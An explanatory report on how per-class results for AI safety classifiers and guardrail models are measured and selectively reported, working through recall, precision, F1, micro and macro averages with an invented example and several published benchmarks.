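# Selective per-class metric reporting in claims about AI safety classifiers

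## What a safety classifier does and how it is scored

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as harmless or as belonging to one or more classes of harm, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm. Online platforms run classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on chatbot users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Developers usually publish test results with a classifier, but most people often see only a single score for all classes combined, or the scores for a few classes on which it did well. A classifier with high scores of this kind can still miss most of the harmful content in another class. Selective per-class metric reporting means publishing true figures that will lead readers to a false conclusion about such a class.

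### From text to flag

A classifier's developers first write a taxonomy, which is a set of harm categories with a description of what each covers. These categories become the classifier's classes, and it checks only for them. There is no standard taxonomy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early Meta classifier for chatbots with six classes, one of which covers everything about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's moderation model has 13 classes, three of which concern self-harm: one for content that promotes or depicts it, one for a speaker's own intent, and one for encouragement and instructions. Good results for "self-harm" in two reports may therefore cover different content.

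The classifier gives each item a score for every class, normally between 0 and 1, where a higher score means greater confidence that the item belongs to that class. If the score reaches a threshold, the classifier flags the item for that class. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, includes a full sample result for a still from a war film. Violence scores 0.86 and is flagged. Graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not flagged, and the other eleven scores are all below 0.01. The result also includes one overall flag, which is true for this image. Seven of the 13 classes, including hate and harassment, cover text only, so the model does not check for them in an image sent without text.

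*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that returns 14 scores and flags an item when any of them reaches 0.5. The model can therefore flag an item because of its score for the wrong class. In one of the paper's tests, with a stricter threshold, the model flagged 86.5% of the requests for sexual content, but only 74.0% of the requests had a high enough score for sexual content. The other flagged requests scored high on a different class, and the paper names sex crimes as an overlapping class. The per-class figure therefore depends on whether "caught" means flagged under any class or under the right one.

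Some classifiers are language models that write out their verdict. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The probability the model assigned to the first word can serve as a score.

### Where the classifier sits

A safety classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs is called a guardrail. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with the guardrail maker NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the chatbot does, and blocking a prompt there also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard reads the chatbot's answer before the user does, which matters when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful reply. Some products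 have only one of these guards. OpenAI's image generator has both, with a monitor that checks the text and images going in and then the finished picture.

What happens after a classifier flags a request varies widely. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains the consequences for users. In the company's apps, a request about offensive hacking techniques or much of biology normally goes to a less capable Claude model, with a notice of the switch. An attempt to extract the model's reasoning gets no answer from either model. The classifiers also check whatever the chatbot reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

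Outside developers who use OpenAI's free moderation service choose what happens when content is flagged. The guide suggests filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer or acting against the account that submitted it. It also warns against automatically blocking content based on a score, because a chatbot's polite refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request.

Other classifiers are run on conversations that have already happened. With Iris, for example, a team scores its logs and sends the flagged conversations to reviewers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a variant in which Claude gives a short safety assessment after each of its responses, with a priority score for human review. These systems don't block anyone on the spot, but every harmless conversation in the queue takes up some of the reviewers'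 limited time.

### Errors and the metrics built on them

To test a classifier, its makers run it on items that already have labels and compare its outputs with those labels. The labels are the judgments of whoever assigned them, so any mistakes in them affect all the metrics below. For responses in the Iris test set, the labels came from a vote among three language models. A similar jury of models labelled much of the training data. When Ovalle and colleagues compared that jury's labels with those of human annotators, the two agreed on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

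For one class, each comparison has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the classifier flags. A false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it misses. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a harmless item that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it leaves alone. The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
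| Support | TP + FN | How many test items truly belong to the class |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the truly harmful items, the share flagged |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the flagged items, the share truly harmful |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | High only when precision and recall are both high |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the harmless items, the share flagged |
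| AUPRC | Sum over thresholds of (gain in recall × precision) | How well precision holds up as recall rises |

Reports sometimes call recall "detection rate" or "share caught", and some give specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, defines support as the number of times a class occurs among the true labels, so support is the same for every classifier scored on the same test set.

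The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. In biology, a false positive annoys a student who wanted help with homework, but a false negative could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false positives because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier, which in its own testing cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

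Recall means little without a false positive rate next to it, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Zhang and colleagues give the pair: on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the potentially harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. (Their yardstick for "potentially harmful" is the verdict of a stronger classifier, so harm that both systems miss does not count against the 78%.)

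F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 30%, the ordinary mean would be 60%, but F1 is 45%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a classifier that misses a lot and rarely raises a false alarm can have the same F1 as one that misses little and raises many false alarms. Artificial Analysis makes this point about its own headline number, an average F1, and advises buyers in high-stakes fields to look first at recall on the harms that matter to them.

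Some reports also give accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly. Anthropic reported that in one test, a classifier for nuclear weapons queries detected 94.8% of harmful queries, produced no false positives, and labeled 96.2% of all items correctly. Because there were no false positives, every error was a missed harmful query. These misses were 3.8% of all items and 5.2% of the harmful ones, which implies that roughly 73% of the synthetic test items were harmful. Anthropic notes that conversations about nuclear matters are rare in real traffic.

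Every metric so far applies to a single threshold, and the recall and precision at that threshold make up an operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but usually causes more false alarms. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for every threshold. The table uses the formula that scikit-learn calls average precision; measuring the area with trapezoids gives a slightly different result.

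A small case shows the arithmetic. Take ten harmful items and three thresholds:

- At the strictest, the classifier flags four items, all harmful: recall 40%, precision 100%.
- At the middle one it flags 16 items, eight of them harmful: recall 80%, precision 50%.
- At the loosest it flags 50 items, including all ten harmful ones: recall 100%, precision 20%.

The sum is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.64. How much the classifier catches depends on the threshold somebody picks later, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that it catches 64% of anything.

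OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each of the 13 classes on text. Sexual content has the highest, 0.950. Threatening harassment has the lowest, 0.637, and self-harm instructions have the second lowest, 0.673. The list helps show which classes are hard for the model, but a developer cannot use it to work out how many requests for self-harm instructions the model would miss in an app.

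### An invented test with four classes

Some classes of harmful content are more common than others. In the data that Inan and colleagues collected for Llama Guard, 3,915 prompts fell under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm. The invented test below is similarly uneven, with numbers small enough to check by hand. It contains 10,000 items, 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful, and each harmful item belongs to exactly one class. "Caught" means flagged under the right class. All the false alarms fall on harmless items, so the classifier never flags a harmful item under the wrong class.

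| Class | Support | Caught (TP) | Missed (FN) | False alarms (FP) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 800 | 760 | 40 | 40 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 150 | 135 | 15 | 15 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Self-harm instructions | 40 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Weapons instructions | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

For self-harm instructions, the classifier catches 24 of the 40 items, so recall is 24/40, or 60%. It raises 40 flags in this class, 24 right and 16 wrong, so precision is also 60%, and so is F1. Recall and precision are equal in every row because each class has as many false alarms as misses. They are seldom equal in real results, but here it means there is only one number per class to remember.

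The false positive rate does not follow the same pattern. For weapons instructions it is 7 out of 9,000, or 0.08%, the lowest of the four classes, even though seven of the ten weapons flags are wrong. The rate is low because it divides those seven errors by the number of harmless items rather than by the ten flags.

### What counts as selective reporting

Here, reporting is selective when a published figure is true but leads a reasonable reader to believe something false about a class. Suppose the maker of the invented classifier advertises protection against all four harms and correctly adds that it catches 95% of harassment and 90% of sexual content. A school choosing a filter for its pupils would expect a similar rate for self-harm instructions, but the classifier catches only 24 of 40 such items, or 60%.

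The numbers in the advertisement are correct, so its fault is different from fabrication. If the maker had claimed 95% recall on self-harm instructions, that number would be false, and anyone with the test data could prove it by counting.

Not every omission is selective. If the recalls had been 95, 94, 93 and 92%, the same two-number advertisement would have been an honest summary, because it would have given the school a correct expectation. A summary of a classifier with a bad class can also be honest if it tells the reader about that class. The abstract of *Iris Content Guard* states that the model catches 78.6% of harmful requests when it may flag at most 5% of harmless ones. In the main text, Ovalle and colleagues report a lower figure of 61.1% (96 of 157) for requests about chemical weapons, and they name chemical weapons among the classes in which a rival model does better. A table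 lists the support and the share caught for all 14 classes. Readers of the paper therefore have the per-class results they need, but readers of a product page that gave only the same 78.6% would not.

Most people who choose a filter for a school or a forum are not statisticians. If an advertisement names four harms but gives results for only two, they may assume the results for the other two are similar, though a statistician might infer nothing about them. How reasonable that assumption is depends on who the figures are for and what is presented with them, and fair-minded people will disagree about some cases.

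The definition does not depend on intent. A team may have a respectable reason for leaving out weapons instructions, such as having only ten examples and distrusting the result, but the school still ends up with the wrong expectation. Showing that an inference about a class is false requires the result for that class, which an outsider often does not have. Without it, the outsider can fairly claim only that the published figures do not support the inference.

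## Rare classes, weak classes and critical classes

In the invented test, weapons instructions had the fewest examples, the lowest recall and the gravest consequences if an item got through. In real classifiers, these three properties need not occur together. A class is rare when few items belong to it, weak when the classifier performs clearly worse on it than on the others, and critical when a single miss can do severe harm. In published tests, some critical classes are among the best detected and some very common ones are among the worst, so a reader cannot reliably guess which classes an average conceals without seeing figures for them.

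A class can also be rare in one dataset and common in another. Harmful nuclear queries, for example, made up most of Anthropic's test but are rare in its real traffic. Detection depends most on how many examples the classifier saw in training, which outsiders seldom know. The number of test examples affects only how precisely the test measures detection. Whether a class is critical is a judgment about consequences, which people can make before any testing.

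### Fourteen models and eight classes

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 open models on 79,331 English text samples, 43,393 of them unsafe. Eleven of the models are language models adapted to screen chatbots. The other three are much smaller classifiers, including one that detects only hate speech and one that detects impoliteness.

The samples came from four public datasets. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplied 67,521. BeaverTails, which human annotators labeled, supplied 11,553. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of requests that a chatbot should refuse, added only 257. The team kept material that fit one of eight classes and dropped the rest, including material about terrorism, weapons and cybercrime.

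Every model's output counted as either "safe" or "unsafe", so recall for a class is the share of its samples that the model flagged as unsafe, whether or not it identified the right harm. The table gives the mean over all 14 models and the results for four of them.

| Class | Samples | Mean recall | Qwen Guard | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 4 | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 173 | 78% | 97.7% | 96.0% | 81.5% | 41.6% |
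| Violence | 6,703 | 71% | 98.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 18.6% |
| Hate speech | 13,697 | 62% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 32.8% | 48.3% |
| Sexual content | 11,084 | 59% | 89.1% | 64.3% | 29.7% | 77.5% |
| Health misinformation | 591 | 57% | 82.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% | 21.5% |
| Harassment | 23,345 | 54% | 77.8% | 16.5% | 18.6% | 89.5% |
| Profanity | 5,600 | 51% | 76.3% | 14.4% | 12.1% | 92.3% |
| Threats | 17,187 | 43% | 72.6% | 34.3% | 20.5% | 44.2% |

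Self-harm, a critical class, is by far the rarest here, yet the models detected it best. They did worst on threats, the second most common class. Across the eight classes, the rank correlation between sample count and mean recall is about −0.48, where 1 would mean that the most common classes always had the highest recall and −1 that the rarest did. Eight classes are too few to read much into that, but it doesn't support the idea that models detect rare classes less well.

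The three small classifiers, which were not designed to cover all these harms, lower the averages. Without them, mean recall is about 90% for self-harm and 46% for threats, so the gap widens.

The differences within a single model are larger still. Google's ShieldGemma caught 96.0% of self-harm samples but only 14.4% of profanity. Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's classifier, caught 81.5% and 12.1% on the same two classes. A forum owner who saw only ShieldGemma's self-harm result would badly overestimate how well it catches harassment, where it caught 16.5%. Its overall recall was 45.5%, and a crisis service given only that figure would reject a model that caught nearly all the self-harm samples in this test.

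Of the four classifiers, Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest overall recall (84.0%) and the smallest gaps between classes, counting its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe samples. These false alarms cannot be broken down by class, because safe samples don't belong to any of the classes.

### How much of the ranking comes from the data

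All 173 self-harm samples came from BeaverTails, while threats came mainly from RealToxicityPrompts. All 11 language models had higher recall on BeaverTails than on RealToxicityPrompts. WildGuard, for instance, caught 93.1% of the unsafe samples in BeaverTails and 66.6% of those in RealToxicityPrompts, and Llama Guard 4 caught 63.1% and 22.0%. Some of the gap between self-harm and threats may therefore come from the difference between the datasets. Separating the two effects would require testing enough samples of both classes from the same source.

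A second reason for caution is that the RealToxicityPrompts labels rest on scores from Perspective API, an automated service that rates text for toxicity. Each sample has an opening and a continuation. Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of the two parts on each of seven kinds of toxicity, took the highest average, and called the sample unsafe if that average exceeded 0.5. So a "miss" on this source means that a guard model's result differed from a label based on another classifier's scores. The study also tested prompts only, so a label may depend partly on a continuation that the guard model was not given.

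Many of these labels were borderline. Of the 31,583 unsafe samples from this source, 24,021 (76%) scored no higher than 0.7. The team repeated the analysis with the cutoff at 0.7. On RealToxicityPrompts alone, Qwen Guard's recall rises from 80% to about 89%, so borderline samples account for a good part of its misses. Llama Guard 4's recall rises only from 22% to about 29%, so it also missed most of the text that Perspective API scored as clearly toxic.

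Every safe sample in the benchmark also came from RealToxicityPrompts, so the study measures how often a model flags harmless web text, but not how often it flags a harmless question about medication or violence.

Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. The class counts add up to 78,380, though only 43,393 samples are unsafe, so either many samples count toward several classes or the counts include safe ones. For the GuardReasoner model, the paper gives a recall of 28.7% on harassment in one table and a miss rate of 57.6% in another, but the two should add up to 100%. The broad pattern does not depend on one model, but small differences between classes deserve little weight.

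Some models may also have done badly because of how the team prompted them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard classifies text using a policy that its user writes. Its 20-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.380 (38.0%) with policies that Harsh and colleagues wrote for their classes. Ovalle and colleagues gave the same model their own 14-class policy and measured 0.765 on requests. The comparison is loose because the two test sets are very different, but it is a reason not to treat the lower figure as the model's limit.

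### Other tests, other weak classes

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD*, also known as GuardSet-X, from written rules instead of existing datasets. They collected more than 150 policies, including platform guidelines, company codes of conduct and laws, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. Models with few safety restrictions then wrote text that broke each rule, and a model edited each harmful text as little as possible to make it harmless. The dataset has more than 100,000 items, and its harmless half closely resembles its harmful half.

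The team tested 19 guardrails. Their F1 depended heavily on the field the rules came from, as these four show:

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3B | Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 0.621 | 0.760 | 0.711 | 0.202 |
| EU AI Act | 0.053 | 0.566 | 0.679 | 0.025 |
| Finance | 0.585 | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.000 |
| Law | 0.566 | 0.764 | 0.802 | 0.006 |
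| Code generation | 0.390 | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.003 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.835 | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.033 |

Llama Guard 4 is close to the best of these models on cybersecurity, but it caught 3.8% of the harmful items on the EU AI Act. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught almost no harmful items outside social media.

Scores also varied widely among a single platform's rules. For Instagram, Kang and colleagues report a mean F1 of 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation, such as pretending to be someone else. The hate speech column in their full results averages 0.644, which is still much higher than 0.273. Neither class is as critical as weapons instructions, and identity misrepresentation is arguably the less dangerous of the two.

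The same study has some evidence that classifiers can perform better on more severe harms. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five of the strongest guardrails had all flagged, and added text designed to fool the classifiers. Under the EU AI Act's rules, the guardrails resisted this text better on practices that the law bans outright than on less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. However, the test included only items the guardrails had already caught, so it does not measure the share of dangerous items they catch in the first place.

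Class size cannot explain the differences between Llama Guard 3's per-class scores in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026). The test used 1,176 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, sorted into seven classes. Physical harm and sensitive information each had 200 prompts, but the 8-billion-parameter version of the model had an F1 of 0.775 on physical harm and 0.389 on sensitive information. Self-harm and illicit acts each had 100 prompts, and the same version had an F1 of 0.684 on self-harm and 0.384 on illicit acts, which covers nonviolent crimes such as fraud and drug offenses.

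Every prompt in this set is harmful, so the only false alarms it can record are flags for the wrong class. These F1 scores therefore measure whether the model names the correct harm, and a model could block a prompt about fraud and still lose points for calling it something else. Across the paper's wider benchmark, though, the models more often missed an item by marking it safe than by assigning it to a neighboring class.

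Physical harm, the highest-scoring class here, combines instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with other violence. A reader cannot tell from a high score on this class how the model handles the weapons instructions.

### Weapons and child safety

Tests with separate results for these critical classes are harder to find. Ovalle and colleagues report such results for Iris and seven other open models, each limited to flagging at most 5% of safe items. The "best other" columns give the highest result that any other model achieved on each class, so the figures in them come from different models.

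| Class | Requests: Iris | Requests: best other | Responses: Iris | Responses: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 81.5% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 53.6% |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% | 65.6% | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 76.6% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 81.2% |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 73.3% | 58.9% | 94.9% | 43.0% |
| Grooming | 88.3% | 70.8% | 89.5% | 54.7% |
| Sex crimes | 73.6% | 56.3% | 95.2% | 66.7% |
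| Self-harm | 75.3% | 68.8% | 93.2% | 51.4% |

Iris caught 72% of requests in the three weapons classes combined and 81% of requests in the other classes. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from chemical weapons, its weakest class on requests. Chemical weapons also had the most test requests, so here too the weakest class was not rare in the test. Biological weapons, which are at least as dangerous, scored above the average for all classes. Grooming was the best class on requests but one of the worst on responses.

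In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, none of the other models caught more than 51.4% of the harmful self-harm responses, while a smaller version of one of them, Qwen Guard, had caught 97.7% of the self-harm samples in the earlier study by Harsh and colleagues. The later test scored responses as well as prompts, and it allowed a false positive rate of 5%, where Qwen Guard had run at about 46%. Ovalle and colleagues also built the test around the policy they had trained Iris on, which favors Iris. A claim that a classifier is "weak on self-harm" therefore depends on the test conditions, and a buyer would need to know them before relying on it.

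An independent test found better results. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems and wrote or collected 100 harmful prompts for each of 11 classes. One class covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, another covers harm to minors, and another covers self-harm. The system that did best on prompts, a version of Qwen Guard, flagged 94.9% of the harmful ones and none of the 300 harmless ones. It missed about 56 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. With 100 prompts per class, at most one class could have a recall below 50%, and none could be below 44%.

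But this was an easy test, because the team deliberately left out borderline content. It may have been easier still for harm to minors. For ethical reasons, nobody on the team wrote prompts for that class by hand, and they filled part of the gap with prompts from a language model. When Waibl and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt across their dataset, 20 of 24 systems did better on the synthetic ones, with a median advantage of 2.8 percentage points. The difference is small, but the same problem affects other dangerous classes. The more dangerous the material is, the more reason there is not to write realistic examples of it, which makes a good score on the class weaker evidence.

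### Why a class is weak

**Little training data.** A classifier can be weak on a class that is rare in its training data if the developers do nothing to correct for this. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested this. They had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller models to reproduce its labels. Only about 1,300 of the prompts were about self-harm. For that class, a model trained on such data can get almost every item right by always answering "no".

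To counter this, the team made each positive example count more in training. The weight for a class was the square root of its number of negative examples divided by its number of positive ones, up to a limit of 12. For self-harm, with 1,300 positives in 97,000 prompts, the weight is about 8.6, so missing one self-harm prompt adds as much to the training loss as missing eight or nine would without it. The team then retrained one small network without any weights. Its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of all harmful prompts it flagged fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. They tested only this one network with one random seed, but the drop is much too large to put down to chance.

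Iris uses a different remedy. A harmful example in its training data usually has a label for one class and none for the other 13. The developers used each harmful example as a negative for at most one unrelated class, and they gave no class more of these negatives than it had positive examples. Treating every missing label as a "no" would have given the rare classes a very large number of negatives, some of them wrong, because harms such as fraud and other illegal activity often overlap.

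Later versions of a classifier can also improve on classes that earlier ones neglected. Under Instagram's rules, Kang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.045 on misinformation for the first Llama Guard and 0.692 for Llama Guard 4. On cybersecurity, the score rose from 0.472 to 0.797. The first version already did well on hate speech, with a score of 0.769, which rose to 0.777 with Llama Guard 3 and then fell to 0.734. Progress on child sexual exploitation was modest or inconsistent, so developers' attention to new classes did not automatically improve results on this older, critical class.

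A class can have plenty of examples and still be vaguely defined. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues defined "harmful advice" to include bad medical, legal and financial advice, as in the AILuminate standard, and any other harm presented as advice. On their full benchmark, recall for this class was about 14%, both for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and for a network with about 4 million parameters. The models mostly labeled these prompts as safe, or as illicit acts because they discussed a crime.

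The team blames the definition, because models of such different sizes failed in the same way. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the small models learned from Llama Guard 3's labels and would have inherited its blind spots whatever their size. The kind of mistake is better evidence that the definition is at fault. If a prompt asks for advice on committing fraud, "harmful advice" and "illicit acts" are both reasonable labels, but the test accepts only one. The team proposes returning to the narrower standard definition. A new test with those labels would show how much of the weakness disappears.

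Some harmful text contains no obviously harmful words. "I know where your daughter goes to school" can be a threat or small talk, depending on the conversation. Harsh and colleagues suggest that this explains why Llama Guard 4 missed 83.0% of the samples in what they call implicit categories, compared with 18.9% in explicit ones. They suspect that the model relies on keywords. But the 83.0% is almost exactly the average of its miss rates on harassment, profanity and threats. Profanity is hardly implicit, and a model that relied on keywords should catch it more easily than any other class.

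There is better evidence that context matters. Kang and colleagues compared single requests or statements with whole conversations, leaving out five guardrails that performed very poorly. Of the other 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations in code generation, and 13 did in cybersecurity. The Iris results on chemical weapons also suggest this, since the model caught a far larger share of the harmful responses than of the harmful requests. A request can look like ordinary chemistry, but a response that explains how to make the weapon is much harder to mistake for anything else. The Iris comparison is imperfect because requests and responses have separate thresholds and the test includes requests that its makers chose as gray areas.

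**Policy mismatch.** A classifier may also miss a harm because its developers didn't design it to detect that harm. This is a more convincing explanation for Llama Guard 4's 12.1% on profanity. The model's 14 categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, the industry group behind AILuminate. They cover harms such as violent crime, hate, sexual content and self-harm, but not profanity or ordinary harassment. EthicalEye, a toxicity detector, showed the opposite pattern, catching 92.3% of profanity and 18.6% of violence. Many of the low scores in the tests by Kang and colleagues probably have the same cause, because few guardrail developers chose their classes with the EU AI Act's list of banned practices in mind.

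Such results matter to a forum that has to keep out harassment, even though they are a poor measure of quality for ranking models. A classifier whose taxonomy omits harassment lets through as much of it as one that was trained on the class and failed to learn it. The cause matters when somebody tries to fix the problem, because more examples of the existing classes will not enable the model to detect a class that its taxonomy leaves out.

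## Micro, macro and weighted averages

A classifier with 14 classes has 14 recalls and 14 F1 scores, but its makers usually want a single figure for the abstract or the product page. They commonly use one of three averages. A micro average adds up the counts for all the classes and then computes the metric once. A macro average computes the metric for each class and takes the plain mean. A weighted average also takes the mean of the class metrics, but weights each class by its support. The results can differ widely. On the invented test, the same classifier has a micro F1 of 92.2% and a macro F1 of 68.75%, while its F1 on weapons instructions is 30%.

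### The arithmetic

| Average | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Sum of TP / sum of (TP + FN) | 2 × sum of TP / (2 × sum of TP + sum of FP + sum of FN) |
| Macro | Sum of class recalls / number of classes | Sum of class F1s / number of classes |
| Weighted | Sum of (support × recall) / sum of supports | Sum of (support × F1) / sum of supports |

Every sum runs over the classes, and the definitions follow the scikit-learn documentation. The invented classifier caught 922 of the 1,000 harmful items (760 + 135 + 24 + 3), so its micro recall is 92.2%. It had 78 misses and 78 false alarms, so its micro precision and micro F1 are also 92.2%. Its macro F1 is the mean of the four class F1 scores, (95% + 90% + 60% + 30%) / 4 = 68.75%.

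Of the 1,000 harmful items, 800 are harassment and only ten are weapons instructions, so the micro average mostly measures performance on harassment. If the classifier stopped catching any weapons instructions, it would lose three true positives, and micro recall would drop only from 92.2% to 91.9%. The last column below combines that failure with a rise in harassment recall from 95% to 96%.

| Recall | Original | Weapons at 0% | Weapons at 0%, harassment at 96% |
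|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 92.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Macro | 68.75% | 61.25% | 61.5% |
| Worst class | 30% | 0% | 0% |

After both changes, the developers could truthfully announce that overall recall had risen by half a point, even though the new version would miss every request for weapons instructions.

Weighted recall has no row in the table because it equals micro recall. Multiplying each class's recall by its support gives its true positives, and for the four classes these again total 922 (800 × 95% + 150 × 90% + 40 × 60% + 10 × 30%). A report that prints both figures is therefore printing one result twice, so the second does not confirm the first. When each item has one class, as in the invented test, both also equal the share of harmful items caught under the right class. When an item can belong to several classes, both averages count it once for each class, so they still equal each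 other but may not equal that share.

scikit-learn's documentation adds that weighted recall equals accuracy. That is true if "harmless" counts as one of the classes, and including it would make the invented classifier look much better. Assuming that the 78 false alarms fell on 78 different items, the classifier correctly left 8,922 harmless items alone. Together with the 922 it caught, that makes 9,844 correct results out of 10,000, or 98.4%.

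In the invented test, weighted F1 equals micro F1, at 92.2%, only because F1 equals recall in every class. The two generally differ, and weighted F1 can even fall outside the range between weighted precision and weighted recall.

### When each average is useful

Micro recall estimates the chance that the classifier catches a harmful item drawn at random from the test set. A forum needs this figure to estimate how much harmful material will get past the filter. If its harmful posts have the same mix of classes as the invented test, about 78 in every 1,000 will get through. The figure is misleading when somebody reads it as the recall for a particular class, or when one missed post about weapons matters more than dozens of missed insults.

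Macro recall is the chance that a classifier correctly labels an item picked at random from a randomly chosen class (Opitz, 2024, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*). If harassment became twice as common in the test but no harder to detect, micro recall would change but macro recall would not. The macro average therefore suits a developer who doesn't know which harms a customer will face, or a researcher who wants to know whether a method works on rare classes as well as common ones.

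Equal weights are still a choice, and they have little to do with how dangerous the classes are. In the invented test, the macro average gives a missed weapons request 80 times the weight of a missed insult only because there are 80 times as many insults. The weight of each type of harm also depends on how many classes the developers split it into. Three of the 13 classes in OpenAI's moderation model concern self-harm, so self-harm would make up 23% of a macro average over that list. In the first Llama Guard, which has one self-harm class out of six, it would make up 17%.

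The case for weighted F1 is weaker. Opitz could find no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy and points out that an extra error can sometimes raise the score. Weighting is more useful when the buyer sets the weights. Suppose a school expects its harmful traffic to be 50% harassment, 20% sexual content, 25% self-harm instructions and 5% weapons instructions. With the class recalls from the invented test, the filter should catch 0.5 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.05 × 30%, or 82% of harmful items, which is ten points below the micro average. The school can calculate this only if the maker has published the recall for each class.

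### When the macro average is the higher one

Researchers often regard macro F1 as the stricter figure. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes it as "harder than micro on imbalanced datasets", because a model that never predicts a rare label scores zero on that label. On a set of Reuters news stories, one method kept predicting the common label "earn" and had a micro F1 of 41.6% but a macro F1 of only 10.9%. A second method that avoided this overuse raised macro F1 to 38.2% with almost no change in micro F1, so anyone who looked only at the micro average would have missed the improvement.

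Safety classifiers can show the same pattern. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations with 15 harm classes. Macro F1 over the harm classes was lower than micro F1 for every system listed in the paper: existing guardrails, the same guardrails after further training, and systems that pass each conversation to specialist models.

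This happens when the rare classes are the weak ones. As the previous section showed, they often are not. For recall, the relationship is exact:

micro recall − macro recall = sum over classes of (class's share of harmful items − 1 / number of classes) × class recall

A class's factor in this sum is positive if the class has more than an equal share of the items and negative if it has less. The total is positive if recall tends to rise with class size and negative if recall tends to fall. If harassment and weapons instructions swapped recalls in the invented test, the macro average would stay at 68.75%, but micro recall would drop to about 41%.

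The study of 14 guard models by Harsh and colleagues includes cases where the macro average is the more flattering figure. The overall recalls below are from the paper, and the class means were calculated for this report from the paper's table of recall on eight classes.

| Model | Overall recall | Plain mean of the eight class recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 74.1% |
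| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 54.2% |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 56.1% |

The macro average is higher for 11 of the 14 models. Llama Guard 4 gains the most of the six shown because it did badly on harassment and threats, the two most common classes, and well on self-harm and violence, which have far fewer samples. The macro average gives its 81.5% on 173 self-harm samples the same weight as its 18.6% on 23,345 harassment samples.

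The three exceptions are the small classifiers EthicalEye, PoliteGuard and MetaHateBERT, which all did better on harassment than on most of their other classes. The choice of average also changes the order of two of them, with EthicalEye ahead of PoliteGuard on overall recall but behind it on the class mean.

The overall figures are not exact micro averages of the class figures, because the class counts add up to far more than the number of unsafe samples. Weighting Llama Guard 4's class recalls by those counts gives 28.3% instead of 33.3%. Both are well below 41.7%, so the direction of the difference is the same whichever one is used.

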